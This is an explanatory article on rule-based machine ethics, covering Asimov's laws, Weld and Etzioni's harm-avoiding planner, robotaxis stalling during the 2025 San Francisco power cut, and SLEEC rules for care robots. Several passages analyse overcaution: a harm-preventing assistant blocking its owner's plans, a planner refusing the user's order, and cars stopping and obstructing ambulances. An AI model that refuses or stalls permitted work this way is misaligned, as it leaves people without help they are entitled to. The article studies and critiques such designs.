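# Rule-based machine ethics: when hand-written rules can govern robots and autonomous agents

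## What a rule-based ethical controller is

Machine ethics is the study of how to build computers and robots whose own actions meet ethical standards, whereas older work on the ethics of computing is about what people may do with their machines. Rule-based ethical control is one approach to machine ethics, in which people write ethical rules in advance and engineers build the machine to obey them. A rule may be as narrow as a speed limit or as broad as a ban on harming anyone. The machine may be a robot or just software, such as a program that approves card payments.

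Machine ethics starts to matter once a machine chooses its actions without a person approving each one. When the philosopher Colin Allen drove from Texas to California, he did not try one of his credit cards until he was near the Pacific. Because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from his home and there were no payments along the way, the card company's computer flagged the account and refused him petrol. A phone call fixed the problem. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a life-saving operation in the same way. They add that hundreds of engineers contribute to such systems, and often no single person or team understands how the whole system will respond to something new.

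### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

Most researchers divide the field as Allen, Smit and Wallach did in their 2005 paper *Artificial Morality*. Rule-based ethical control is another name for the top-down approach, in which designers start from rules or an ethical theory and build the control system to follow them. Ronald Arkin's design for military robots, for example, includes an ethical governor, a separate component that checks each proposed action against the laws of war before the robot carries it out.

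In a bottom-up approach, a machine learns how to act ethically instead of following hand-written rules. Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* describes a machine that tries out courses of action and learns from the rewards it receives for praiseworthy ones. Somebody still has to make the ethical judgment about what earns a reward.

Hybrid systems start from principles that people chose and learn the rest. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a medical advice program from 2006 whose programmers took an established set of principles of biomedical ethics and had the software derive more general rules from training cases. If a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life, the program treats the refusal as less than fully autonomous, because the patient may not foresee the consequences. It then advises the nurse to try again to change the patient's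 mind, but the nurse can ignore the advice. The programmers built the system as a proof of concept and never tried it in a hospital.

Designers who train a system don't have to turn morality into exact rules. No complete formalisation of common-sense morality exists, as Fisher, List and colleagues concede in *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 research seminar. But training needs many examples labelled with the right answers, and moral philosophers disagree about those answers too.

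### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The philosopher James Moor made a different distinction, based on where in the machine the ethics sits. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he defines an implicit ethical agent as one with ethical considerations built into its design. One of his examples is the cash machine, which pays out the right amount, checks that the account holds the money and often caps the day's withdrawals. Nothing inside it represents honesty or theft. An explicit ethical agent has general principles, applies them to the situation at hand and works out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Moor illustrated this kind of agent with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots.

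Moor's lowest category is the ethical impact agent, which is any machine whose actions do some good or harm, even a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. His highest is the full ethical agent, which also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Rule-based controllers can be either implicit or explicit agents in Moor's terms. A speed cap in a motor's circuitry is a hand-written rule in an implicit agent. The more demanding case is an explicit agent, which consults its rules as it decides. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 such systems, gives a usable test for explicit agents, which is whether a reader can find the normative premises directly in the program or in its reasoning.

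### Asimov's Three Laws and what they take for granted

The best-known hand-written rules for machines come from a magazine story. In *Runaround* (1942), Asimov set out three laws for his robots:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people's orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

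The story is about these laws going wrong. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium, which their station needs to stay protected from the sun. Speedy does not come back, and they find it running in circles around the selenium pool and babbling Gilbert and Sullivan.

As worded, the laws form a strict ranking in which an order always takes priority over self-preservation. In the robot's brain, though, they work as forces of varying strength. One engineer gives the order casually, so the Second Law pushes Speedy forward only weakly. The manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law because this model is so expensive. Corrosive gas hangs over the pool, so the danger grows as Speedy approaches, and he ends up running along the ring where the two forces balance. The engineers release more gas to drive him away, but this only shifts the ring for a while. One of them then walks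 out into lethal sunlight, and the First Law, which outweighs the other two, makes Speedy come to the rescue. The failure comes from a mismatch between the written ranking and the machinery that carries it out, rather than from a badly written law.

To carry out the rescue, Speedy also needs abilities that the laws don't mention, such as recognising the figure in the bulky suit as a human being. Clarke (1993) points out in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that a designer could define "human" by skin colour, height or accent, and the First Law would then protect only the people who fit. Real robots have had a more basic problem, because many of those that "recognised" people in the late 2000s responded to heat and motion, cues that work only in constrained settings.

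Speedy has to foresee harm as well. Wallach and Allen (2008) ask how a robot would know that a surgeon holding a knife over a patient is not about to hurt the patient. Surgery injures the patient at first but treats them in the longer run, so the robot's verdict depends on how far ahead it looks. The ban on harmful inaction makes the problem harder because it has no limit in space or time. Moor observes that, if applied thoroughly, it might oblige robots to roam the world looking for harm to prevent, and a robot personal assistant might block its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

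A robot also has to tell an order from a casual request and grasp what the speaker meant. In another Asimov story that Clarke retells, a robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it and ruins the control mechanism, because a robot's firm pull is far stronger than a person's. Language models have since made ordinary speech much easier for machines to process, but better speech processing does not settle whether a robot should act on orders from a child or a criminal.

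### The chain of parts

A working controller has to supply what Asimov's laws leave out. Imagine a robot in a care home that is carrying hot tea to a resident who asked for it. The home has written two rules. The robot must not bring a hot drink within half a metre of a person who is walking, and it must deliver what a resident orders within one minute. A man with a walking frame steps into the corridor. From there the robot's decision passes through six parts:

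1. Sensing. A camera and a range finder produce images and distances. At this point there is no "man" in the data, only pixels and numbers.
2. Predicates. Software turns the readings into predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the world that a rule can test: "a person is walking in the corridor", "the drink is hot", "a resident ordered this drink".
3. Forecast. The robot predicts the outcome of every action in its action space, the set of all actions it is able to choose from. Suppose there are two. If it drives on, it arrives after 40 seconds and passes 20 centimetres from the man. If it waits for him, it arrives after 90 seconds and passes nobody. Some robots, Alan Winfield's among them, have a separate component for this called a consequence engine.
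4. Rules. The controller tests both predicted outcomes. Driving on breaks the hot-drink rule, and waiting breaks the delivery rule.
5. Priority order. This is a ranking that settles which rule prevails when the robot cannot satisfy them all. The home put the hot-drink rule on top, so waiting wins.
6. Enforcement. The route planner looks only for the fastest way and has already proposed to drive on. An ethical governor withholds that command from the wheels and sends a stop command in its place. Engineers call this runtime enforcement, because the check happens while the machine runs.

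The middle of the chain can be described as a mathematical function. Fisher and colleagues present work that treats the practical content of a moral theory as a "rightness" function, which takes a set of feasible actions and returns those that are morally permissible. In the corridor example, the function takes {drive on, wait} and returns {wait}.

Few real machines have all six parts in sequence. A cash machine, for example, works without a forecast. The planner that proposes actions may also be a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Hand-written rules can still filter that planner's proposed actions before the machine carries them out.

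In this example, each part of the controller relies on the one before it. If the vision software mistakes the man for a coat stand, the controller evaluates the predicate "a person is walking in the corridor" as false. Every later part then works as designed, so the robot would drive on and scald him, and an inspector who read its log afterwards would find no broken rule.

### Obedience, good rules and moral agency

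People who call a robot "ethical" may mean that it obeys its rules, that its rules are good, or that it is a moral agent. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Whether a robot obeys its rules is a technical matter, and engineers can test its obedience and sometimes prove it. The coat-stand case shows that a robot can obey its rules as applied to its own predicates while breaking them in the actual corridor. The rules protect people only if the robot obeys them in the corridor.

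A rule-based controller can enforce bad rules as reliably as good ones. A personal assistant that blocks every risky plan obeys Asimov's First Law perfectly. Nallur notes that in one robot built to follow Asimov's laws, a single typing error in the code could reverse the priorities. Such a robot might protect itself ahead of people, and its controller would enforce the reversed ranking just as reliably as the intended one. Fisher and colleagues warn that a manufacturer that ships one moral code worldwide may also be imposing one culture's morality on another.

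Moral agency requires far more. Kenneth Himma, a philosopher cited by Tolmeijer and colleagues, defines a moral agent as one that makes free choices, deliberates about what it ought to do, and understands and correctly applies moral rules in the standard cases. He holds that this takes consciousness, which nothing in the corridor required. Allen and colleagues defer the issue and ask engineers to make machines act as if they were moral agents. Moor draws a comparison with a chess program, which plays well without being aware that it is playing. Legal responsibility does not depend on consciousness either, because the law treats a robot as a product and holds its owner or manufacturer liable for what it does. Whether rule-based control works therefore depends on whether the machine obeys its rules and how good those rules are, not on whether it is conscious.

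### Why write the rules down, and what has to stay fixed

Explicit rules appeal to designers mainly because other people can read them. The manager of the care home can read the hot-drink rule before the robot arrives and know what the robot should refuse to do. An engineer can also use model checking, which automatically examines every reachable state of a finite system to see whether a stated property always holds. Fisher and colleagues consider the option of formal verification a clear advantage of hand-written constraints. A constraint-based system can also at least report which constraint stopped it, while a system that learned its morality from data may, they warn, be unable to explain why its choices are moral.

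*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* defends rule-based designs on the grounds of the same two benefits, predictable behaviour and decisions open to scrutiny. It then considers the objection that these designs treat ethics as a technical manual, when following a manual is not what people usually mean by moral wisdom. The paper partly concedes this. It leaves hard cases, such as a doctor's choice of whom to treat first, to people, and keeps rule-based machines for settings where the ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers. That seems right, but it doesn't address errors in perception. The robot that scalded the man with a walking frame did so because it mistook him for a coat stand, even though nobody disputes that a robot should not scald him.

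Even sympathetic writers expect rules to work only within limits. Wallach and Allen gave programming robots with rules a "moderate" chance of success, and thought it could succeed for robots in very limited contexts. Allen and colleagues use "bounded morality" to describe a machine that behaves inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits the constraints its designers predicted.

The care-home robot had one corridor, two possible actions, two rules, a ranking that covered the only conflict between them, and a short list of things that might appear in front of it. If it carried the same cup of tea across a street, it could meet a dog, a child on a scooter, a cyclist who may not stop, and a stranger who says he'll take the tea. A better camera or a third rule could let the controller handle some of these changes. Others would leave it with no predicate to test, no reliable forecast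 or no ranking that applies. Designers therefore need to know which features of the setting, the task and the machine must stay fixed for every part of the chain to keep working.

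## Restricting the environment, the task and the actions

Before a machine starts work, its designers can limit where it operates, what job it does and which actions it can take. These limits remove situations, goals and means of harm that nobody listed when writing the rules. If the care home lets its tea robot run only in one corridor with doors at both ends, the rules don't have to mention scooters or dogs. If the robot only delivers drinks, it never receives an order to fetch medicine, so nobody has to write rules about doses. The designers can also build the robot without an arm, so that it cannot drop a resident, and give it a motor too slow for it to run into anybody at speed.

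Limits on actions have a big advantage because they can work even when the robot misreads its surroundings. The robot that scalded a man had sound rules but mistook him for a coat stand. A locked lid on the cup would have prevented the spill despite that mistake. The corridor doors and the drinks-only policy protect people only while the doors stay shut and the staff don't use the robot for other tasks.

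Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that the top-down approach suits problems that designers fully understand and can specify formally, and that such problems normally occur in controlled environments. They add that an algorithm has to specify every scenario in which the machine may need to make an ethical decision. Designers can do that only for a closed environment, where they have listed in advance every object, event and actor that matters.

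### A planner that leaves some things alone

In *The First Law of Robotics*, the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked out in detail what a rule against harm can achieve in a closed environment. They wanted to stop a program from causing damage while it obeys an order. In their main example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

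Their agent is a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. They adopted the standard assumptions of planning research:

- The agent starts with complete and correct information about the world.
- Nothing changes except through the agent's own actions.
- Every action is indivisible, and its effects are completely predictable.

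They also required each action's description to list every predicate the action changes, so the planner never has to infer side effects.

Weld and Etzioni have the user list conditions that the agent must leave alone, using a constraint called dont-disturb, rather than defining harm in general. Suppose a plan takes the world from a starting state W₀ through states W₁ to Wₙ. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that is true in W₀ stays true in every later state. If C is "Gore's files are protected from reading" and one of his files is already readable at the start, the agent doesn't have to protect it, but it must not make any more of his files readable.

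With this wording, an agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can never contradict one another. Constraints that require an agent to make conditions true can conflict, and no general algorithm can determine whether a given set of them does.

For the disk example, the constraint is that every file is either on the backup tape or still on the disk. The planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Before it adds the deletion to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and calculates when the effect would break the constraint. Here the answer is "when paper.tex is not on tape", and it isn't. The planner then has four possible repairs:

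1. Disavow. If the effect was already true before the agent started, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it. This fails here, because paper.tex exists at the start.
2. Confront. Some actions have a given effect only under a certain condition, and the planner can make sure that the condition is false when the action runs. If a command erased only unlocked files, for example, the planner could lock paper.tex first. The plain delete command has no such condition, so this fails too.
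3. Evade. The planner adds a step that keeps the constraint true in spite of the effect. If the agent copies paper.tex to tape first, the file is still "on tape or on disk" after the deletion.
4. Refuse. The planner drops the action and looks for another way to free up space, such as deleting a file that already has a backup.

The agent can therefore back up the file or leave it alone. If no safe plan exists, it refuses the user's order, because dont-disturb outranks orders just as Asimov's First Law outranks his Second.

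The check takes little computation. If an action has e effects and a constraint contains c basic statements, comparing them takes time proportional to e × c. Weld and Etzioni chose this design over more expressive ones for that reason. An agent that scores every state of the world might have to examine every possible plan to find the best, and one that had to prove each action harmless in a general logic of time would face an intractable problem. The search for a plan can still take longer with the check. If refusing actions rules out the short plans, the planner may have to search much deeper, and it may never finish.

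A weaker constraint, restore(C), lets the agent make C false temporarily. Every instance of C that was true at the start must be true at the end, unless the user's goal itself makes it false. For example, an agent that unpacks compressed mail files to find a message must compress them again afterwards. The user's orders take priority over restore, and dont-disturb takes priority over both.

The planner handles restore in two phases, first finding a safe plan for the goal and then adding cleaning up as a set of extra goals. This works well where actions are reversible, as most are on a computer or in a kitchen. The authors conjecture that clean-up goals rarely interfere with one another, in which case the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. With irreversible actions, the method can fail even though a tidy plan exists. If two actions would both achieve the goal but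 one leaves a mess that nothing can clean up, the planner may choose that one in the first phase, when it ignores tidiness, and it doesn't reconsider the choice later.

Both constraints apply to the agent's own actions, but Asimov's First Law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm. Weld and Etzioni consider adding a name to each constraint, so that dont-disturb with the name "Sam" would make the agent try to stop Sam from deleting files without a backup. They object that the agent has no model of what Sam is trying to do, so it might tidy away things he is still using, and that Sam would probably find the interference annoying. They add that, with incomplete information, the agent might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. A duty to prevent harm would extend the original check from a few listed effects of one proposed action to anything that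 anybody else might do.

### What fails when each assumption is dropped

The paper offers its scheme as an illustration of the technical issues and leaves open how to relax the assumptions of complete information and a static world. The disk example shows why relaxing them is hard.

The check depends on the agent having correct information. If the agent's records wrongly list paper.tex as being on tape, the check finds no conflict and the agent deletes the only copy. If the records don't show whether the file is on tape, the agent has to either refuse the deletion or risk losing the only copy.

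Suppose instead that the records are right but the user keeps working. The agent copies paper.tex to tape at noon, the user adds a page at 12:05, and the agent deletes the file at 12:10. The new page is lost even though every step passed the check. The agent could make the assumption true by locking the file against edits, but that would stop the user from working.

The assumption that actions are indivisible matters more for robots than for software. The definition of dont-disturb covers the state of the world after each action but not during it. This is harmless for a delete command that takes a few milliseconds. But a robot arm moving a box from one shelf to another can hit somebody on the way, even if the starting and final states are both safe.

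When the effects of actions are unpredictable, a plan no longer guarantees its outcome. If the backup command fails once in a thousand times without reporting an error, an agent that copies and then deletes a thousand files has a 63% chance of losing at least one, assuming the failures are independent. The definition doesn't account for probabilities. Either every possible outcome has to satisfy the constraint, in which case the agent refuses nearly everything, or a person has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

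The list of effects can also be incomplete. If a book manuscript loads paper.tex as one of its chapters, deleting the file breaks the book, even if there is a copy on tape. The planner can prevent this only if somebody included that effect in the description of the delete command and wrote a constraint that protects the book.

Whether refusing to act is safe also depends on these assumptions. If the agent is the only cause of change, nothing gets worse while it does nothing, but when people and other machines are also acting, a machine that stops can get in their way.

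### Fences and adapted environments

Engineers can make some of these assumptions true by changing the robot's surroundings. A traditional industrial robot works inside a fence, where parts arrive in the same position each time and nobody else moves anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* treats the typical industrial robot as a machine without AI that works blindly. Such a robot doesn't need to recognise people, because a switch cuts its power when somebody opens the gate. The whole chain from sensing to enforcement therefore needs only one predicate, "the gate is closed", and one response.

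Manufacturers increasingly want people and robots to work side by side. The international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, most recently revised in 2025, covers both robots kept apart from people by guards and robots that share a space with people and slow down, stop or limit their force when someone is close. A robot that slows down for people has to detect them and measure their distance, so perception errors matter again. Limiting force is more like the locked lid, because it reduces the injury even if the robot never detects the person.

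The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls adapting an environment to a machine "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher has a built-in envelope, a closed box in which jets of water can clean dishes without anything like a human hand. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) argues that people have been enveloping the wider world for decades without fully realising it, and that drones and driverless vehicles get around more easily because their surroundings suit them better, not because they have become truly intelligent. That was a fair description in 2011, but it understates how much machine perception has improved since.

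Floridi also warns that people may have to adjust to their machines. If the care home gave every resident a wristband with a radio tag, the robot could detect residents in the corridor without interpreting any images. But they would have to wear the wristbands all day, and because the tags would provide reliable information only about the people wearing them, a visitor without one would face the same danger as the man whom the robot took for a coat stand.

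### Driverless cars and the San Francisco power cut

Charisi and colleagues point out that for decades autonomous machines either worked in a segregated space or could not do damage. Driverless cars can do damage, and they drive on city streets that nobody can fence off, so companies restrict their use in writing. The operational design domain states the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work, such as the places, roads, weather and speeds. California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes a description of the domain for each company it permits to operate in the state.

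An operational design domain lists the conditions in which a vehicle is approved to operate. Unlike a fence, it doesn't keep other conditions out, so if fog comes down on a car that its maker approved only for clear weather, the car or its operator has to notice and respond. A list written for one car can also miss problems that appear only when many cars meet the same condition at once.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

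The requests for confirmation caused the trouble. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and replies slowed down. The cars had instructions to wait for a reply, so some stood still at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches the remaining 4%. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars, since Waymo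 had only 829 cars in the area.

A stopped car can do serious harm even if it hits nobody. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Stopping is nearly always safe for a robot arm behind a fence, but not for a car in traffic, where many other things can change the situation while the car stands still. Some robotaxis even blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. It suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats every car as independent, because some cars have to move before others can.

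Waymo's account does not place the outage outside its operational design domain, and in one sense it was inside, because the company had listed dark signals as a situation and had a rule for them. It had not prepared for a large number of them at once, with all the cars relying on the same remote staff. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety interviewed by Fortune (2025), saw no apparent software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure". That is a reasonable verdict on the software, but the design included the fallback of stopping and asking for help, which could work only if few cars needed help at the same time.

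The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. People now supply one part of the chain, the predicate "there is a power cut in this area", which the cars previously lacked.

It is unclear from Waymo's accounts of the outage how much of the car's driving comes from written rules. "Treat a dark signal as a four-way stop" is a rule that a person can read and debate, but it relies on software that recognises a dark signal in camera images. Engineers train that kind of software on examples because nobody can write out what a dark signal looks like from every angle. The most likely design is a mix of written rules and trained software. *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (Floridi, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical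 car, in which engineers have verified the braking controller under defined conditions while a neural network interprets the images. The outage is therefore good evidence about restrictions and fallbacks, but weak evidence about whether a controller made entirely of rules could drive a car.

### Machines with very few actions

Stopping is a much better fallback for a vacuum cleaner. In *LADYBIRD*, the Swiss machine ethicist Oliver Bendel (2017) describes his design for a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. The robot follows a decision tree, a diagram of successive questions, to determine whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal and how big it is. A cat is too large for the robot to suck in, so cats need no special rule. If the robot finds a ladybird, it stops and may inform the user. Notes at each branch give the moral, economic or technical reason for it.

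Because the robot has one task and almost no choices to make, most of the difficulty lies in recognising the insect. Bendel suggests combining a colour sensor, a check for the pattern of dots and recognition of the whole animal, because a piece of pizza can also be red with dots. If the robot mistakes pizza for a ladybird, it leaves a crumb on the floor, but the opposite mistake kills the insect. A designer can therefore set the robot to stop whenever the identification is uncertain, which would be a bad policy for a car in an intersection.

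The robot was still a design at the start of 2017. *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (Bendel, 2019) reports that three business informatics students built a prototype later that year under Bendel's supervision. They adapted the decision tree, programmed the rules in Java and used ready-made modules for the robot. The small mobile robot could recognise ladybirds "or similar objects" and paused its work when one was present. It shows that the rule is easy to implement, but it was a student prototype that had not proved itself in people's homes.

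Between June 2019 and January 2020, a team at Bendel's university applied the same idea outdoors, building a prototype lawnmower that stops for hedgehogs. Robophilosophy's *The Robot Called HAPPY HEDGEHOG* describes how a thermal camera detects warm objects, which are then examined by image recognition software trained on hundreds of photos. The rule is as simple as before, but the sensing is more elaborate because a lawn at night is less orderly than a living-room floor. Applying the rule now depends on trained software to recognize a hedgehog.

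The robots in *Molecular Robots Obeying Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (Kaminka, Spokoini-Stern and colleagues, 2017) have the smallest action space. They are tiny structures of folded DNA that can open and close, and the researchers built them and tested them in solution. "Worker" robots carry antibody fragments and, when open, attach to targets, which were coated polystyrene beads in the tests. When "guard" robots detect miR-16, a molecule that damaged cells release, they expose strands of DNA that force workers to close.

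The guards and workers form a NOT gate, whose output is the opposite of its input. The workers are active when miR-16 is absent and stop when there is enough of it. In the experiment, the First and Second Laws consist only of this mechanism. The "order" is the task the researchers built into the workers, and "harm" is the concentration of one molecule, miR-16. Another type of robot represents the Third Law by letting the guards and workers interact only at the right ratio, about ten guards to one worker.

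The researchers also re-created *Runaround* in a run of about 24 minutes. When they added DNA strands that mimicked a wrong ratio, worker activity fell and settled at a lower level, as Speedy had settled into his circle. They then added miR-16, which reduced the activity almost to zero. The researchers supplied the damage signal themselves, so no cells were harmed.

The measured behaviour is the net effect of roughly 100 billion DNA robots. The laws hold only for the population as a whole, and a single robot doesn't reliably obey them. That may be acceptable in a drug, where one molecule that disobeys does negligible damage and the rest can stop before the harm adds up. It would not be acceptable in a fleet of cars, where one car that disobeys can kill someone.

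The experiment also covers only half of the First Law, the ban on causing harm. Kaminka and colleagues explain the difficulty with the other half by imagining workers that speed up healing. A blow to the body breaks cells open and releases miR-16, whether or not the robots caused the damage, so the guards would shut the healing robots down just when the patient needs them. Their partial answer is to design a separate mix of guards and workers for every task, so that damage stops surgical robots but activates healing robots. Limiting the robots' actions was not enough, and the researchers had to specify the task as well, because the rule "stop when there is damage" is correct for surgery but harmful for healing.

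### What restriction costs

Each of these limits also prevents the machine from doing some useful work. An industrial robot behind a fence cannot hand a part to a colleague. Weld and Etzioni's agent leaves the disk full if it has no tape drive and every file is irreplaceable. A vacuum cleaner that stops for beetles leaves some of the floor dirty. Bendel concedes that some people want their vacuum cleaner to remove spiders, and suggests that manufacturers sell different versions.

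Floridi has tried to express this trade-off as a formula. He defines the certainty C of a system as 1 minus its highest probability of error on any input. Its scope S is the complexity of its possible inputs plus that of its possible outputs, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that describes them. He conjectures that C × S can never exceed some fixed constant k, so a wider scope would lower the maximum certainty possible. He has no proof, and suspects that the trade-off is an empirical regularity.

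The general idea is plausible and fits the cases above, but the formula cannot be right as it stands. A footnote sets k below 1, while complexity comes in whole bits. A system with perfect certainty would therefore need a scope of less than one bit, which would rule out even the verified braking controller, Floridi's own example of certainty. Designers also cannot use the formula to calculate how much certainty they lose by adding one more street or task.

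In practice, designers find the balance by trial and error. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and they worked in smaller power cuts. Once the fleet had grown, the requests helped to block the streets. The company is now changing its software so that its cars cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out, which reduces delays but also means that a person checks fewer of the cars' decisions.

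Restricting the environment sometimes burdens other people. The care home could close the corridor to residents during every delivery. This would prevent the robot from scalding them there, but the man with the walking frame would have to stay in his room until the tea had gone past.

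## Turning ethical principles into exact rules

Before the tea robot starts work, somebody has to decide whether closing the corridor for deliveries is acceptable, and write the decision as conditions a program can test. The principle of respect for autonomy is too general for this. It gives equal support to letting the man with the walking frame use the corridor and to bringing tea to the resident who ordered it. It also includes no condition that the robot could check with a camera or microphone.

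### From autonomy to a rule about curtains

Much recent work on this problem builds on a method from the University of York. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, explain how to derive what they call SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Their example is a robot that helps people get dressed at home. It has cameras, voice recognition and a touch screen, it controls the curtains, and it can call a support team. The method has five stages:

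1. Principles. Users, carers, lawyers, engineers and others choose the principles that matter for the job, drawing on moral philosophy, law, professional codes and local customs. For the dressing robot these include autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. The list has no ranking.
2. Proxies and capabilities. The group gives each principle a proxy, something concrete that stands in for it. Consent is one proxy for autonomy, and following the user's instructions is another. The group then matches the proxies to the robot's abilities. Because this robot understands speech, they can write a first rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
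3. Concerns. The group looks for ways in which the rule could damage another principle. Here, somebody outside might see the user undressed.
4. Conflicts. Autonomy favours opening the curtains and privacy favours keeping them closed, so the group decides which matters more in this setting. In the example, they choose privacy.
5. Exceptions. The group adds an exception clause, an "unless" part that replaces the normal requirement in a stated circumstance. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. The longer rule then goes back to the third stage.

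On the second pass, the group notices that a refusal could upset the user badly. They judge this harm worse than the loss of privacy, so they add another clause. The robot now opens the curtains when the user tells it to, unless the user is undressed. In that case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

An inspector can test this rule by giving the order in each of the three situations and watching the curtains. But the rule covers only a small part of autonomy, and Townsend and colleagues accept that no set of rules captures a whole principle. A robot can also satisfy a proxy without serving the principle behind it. For example, a user may say yes only because the robot keeps asking, in which case the robot has consent but has done little for the user's autonomy.

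The loop from the fifth stage to the third has no natural end. Townsend and colleagues mention a further exception for night-time, when the lights are off and nobody can see in. They advise rule writers to stop when more refinement would no longer increase their confidence, which depends a good deal on who takes part. Another of their rules requires the robot to close the curtains while it dresses somebody, unless the home is on the third floor or above. That exception would no longer protect the person's privacy if a block of flats were built across the street.

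Some projects may never reach a stable list of rules. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) give the newest version of the method in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. They treat cancelling the robot as a legitimate result, which could happen because the people involved cannot agree or because the rules need an ability that the team cannot build or afford.

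### Working through "when, then, unless"

A SLEEC rule has a default and any number of exception clauses:

When C₀ then O₀, unless C₁ in which case O₁, unless C₂ in which case O₂.

Each C is a condition made of predicates, and each O is an obligation, an action the robot must take. An obligation can include a time limit or a delay.

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine such rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes, and later ran them on real machines. One rule applies during exercise sessions:

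- When the patient is not exercising (C₀), show the next exercise after one minute (O₀),
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected (C₁), in which case encourage them (O₁),
- unless the robot has already encouraged them (C₂), in which case ask on the screen what they want to do (O₂),
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem (C₃), in which case tell the patient that the session is suspended and alert the nurse (O₃).

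Suppose a patient has stopped after six of ten repetitions. The robot has already encouraged her, and she has no physical problem. C₀ is true, so the initial choice is to show the next exercise. C₁ is true and replaces that action with encouragement. C₂ is also true and replaces encouragement with a question on the screen. C₃ is false, so C₂ is the last true clause and determines the action. The robot asks the patient what she wants, such as a longer rest or a drink of water.

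"The last true clause wins" gives the right answer for this patient, but it is not quite how the published code works. The code carries out obligation Oᵢ when every condition from C₀ to Cᵢ is true and the next one is false. In other words, the controller reads the clauses in order and stops at the first false one, even if a later one is true. De Sanctis and colleagues took this reading from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), in which Nicolas Troquard and colleagues translated SLEEC rules into classical logic. Calinescu and colleagues appear to use the other reading, because they let the outermost true exception decide. The two readings differ for some patients who are hurt:

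| Patient who has stopped exercising | Stop at the first false clause | Last true clause wins |
|---|---|---|
| Too few repetitions, already encouraged, not hurt | Ask the patient | Ask the patient |
| Too few repetitions, already encouraged, hurt | Suspend and alert the nurse | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| Too few repetitions, not yet encouraged, hurt | Encourage the patient | Suspend and alert the nurse |
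| All repetitions done, hurt | Show the next exercise | Suspend and alert the nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose the third row deliberately. They want the robot to try encouragement first, so that it doesn't suspend a session when the patient has only lost motivation, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. The fourth row is harder to defend. A patient who finishes the set but strains a shoulder may not count as a severe case, so the robot would show her another exercise a minute later. Anyone reading the rule in English would probably expect the robot to call the nurse.

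### What four experts changed

De Sanctis and colleagues revised their rules through interviews with four experts, held one after another. They asked whether each rule was correct and effective, whether it matched the right principles and labels, and whether any rules were missing. The experts mostly approved, but they made several changes:

- The first expert helped to add a rule for patients who complain of being tired. The robot encourages them, unless they prefer to exercise in silence.
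- The rule for starting a session originally ended with a clause about physical discomfort. After comments from two experts, it dealt with a conflict between privacy and heat: if a patient wants the door closed but the room is too warm, the robot asks for permission to keep it open. Two supplementary rules cover the patient's answer.
- The experts disagreed about a clause that stops the robot from sharing medical data without consent. Two thought that it protected autonomy, and one thought that it simply reflected a legal requirement. The researchers sided with the one. This changed the label but not what the robot does.
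- One expert pointed out that a rule about data affects both the patient and the person asking, so the researchers now record whose interests each principle protects.

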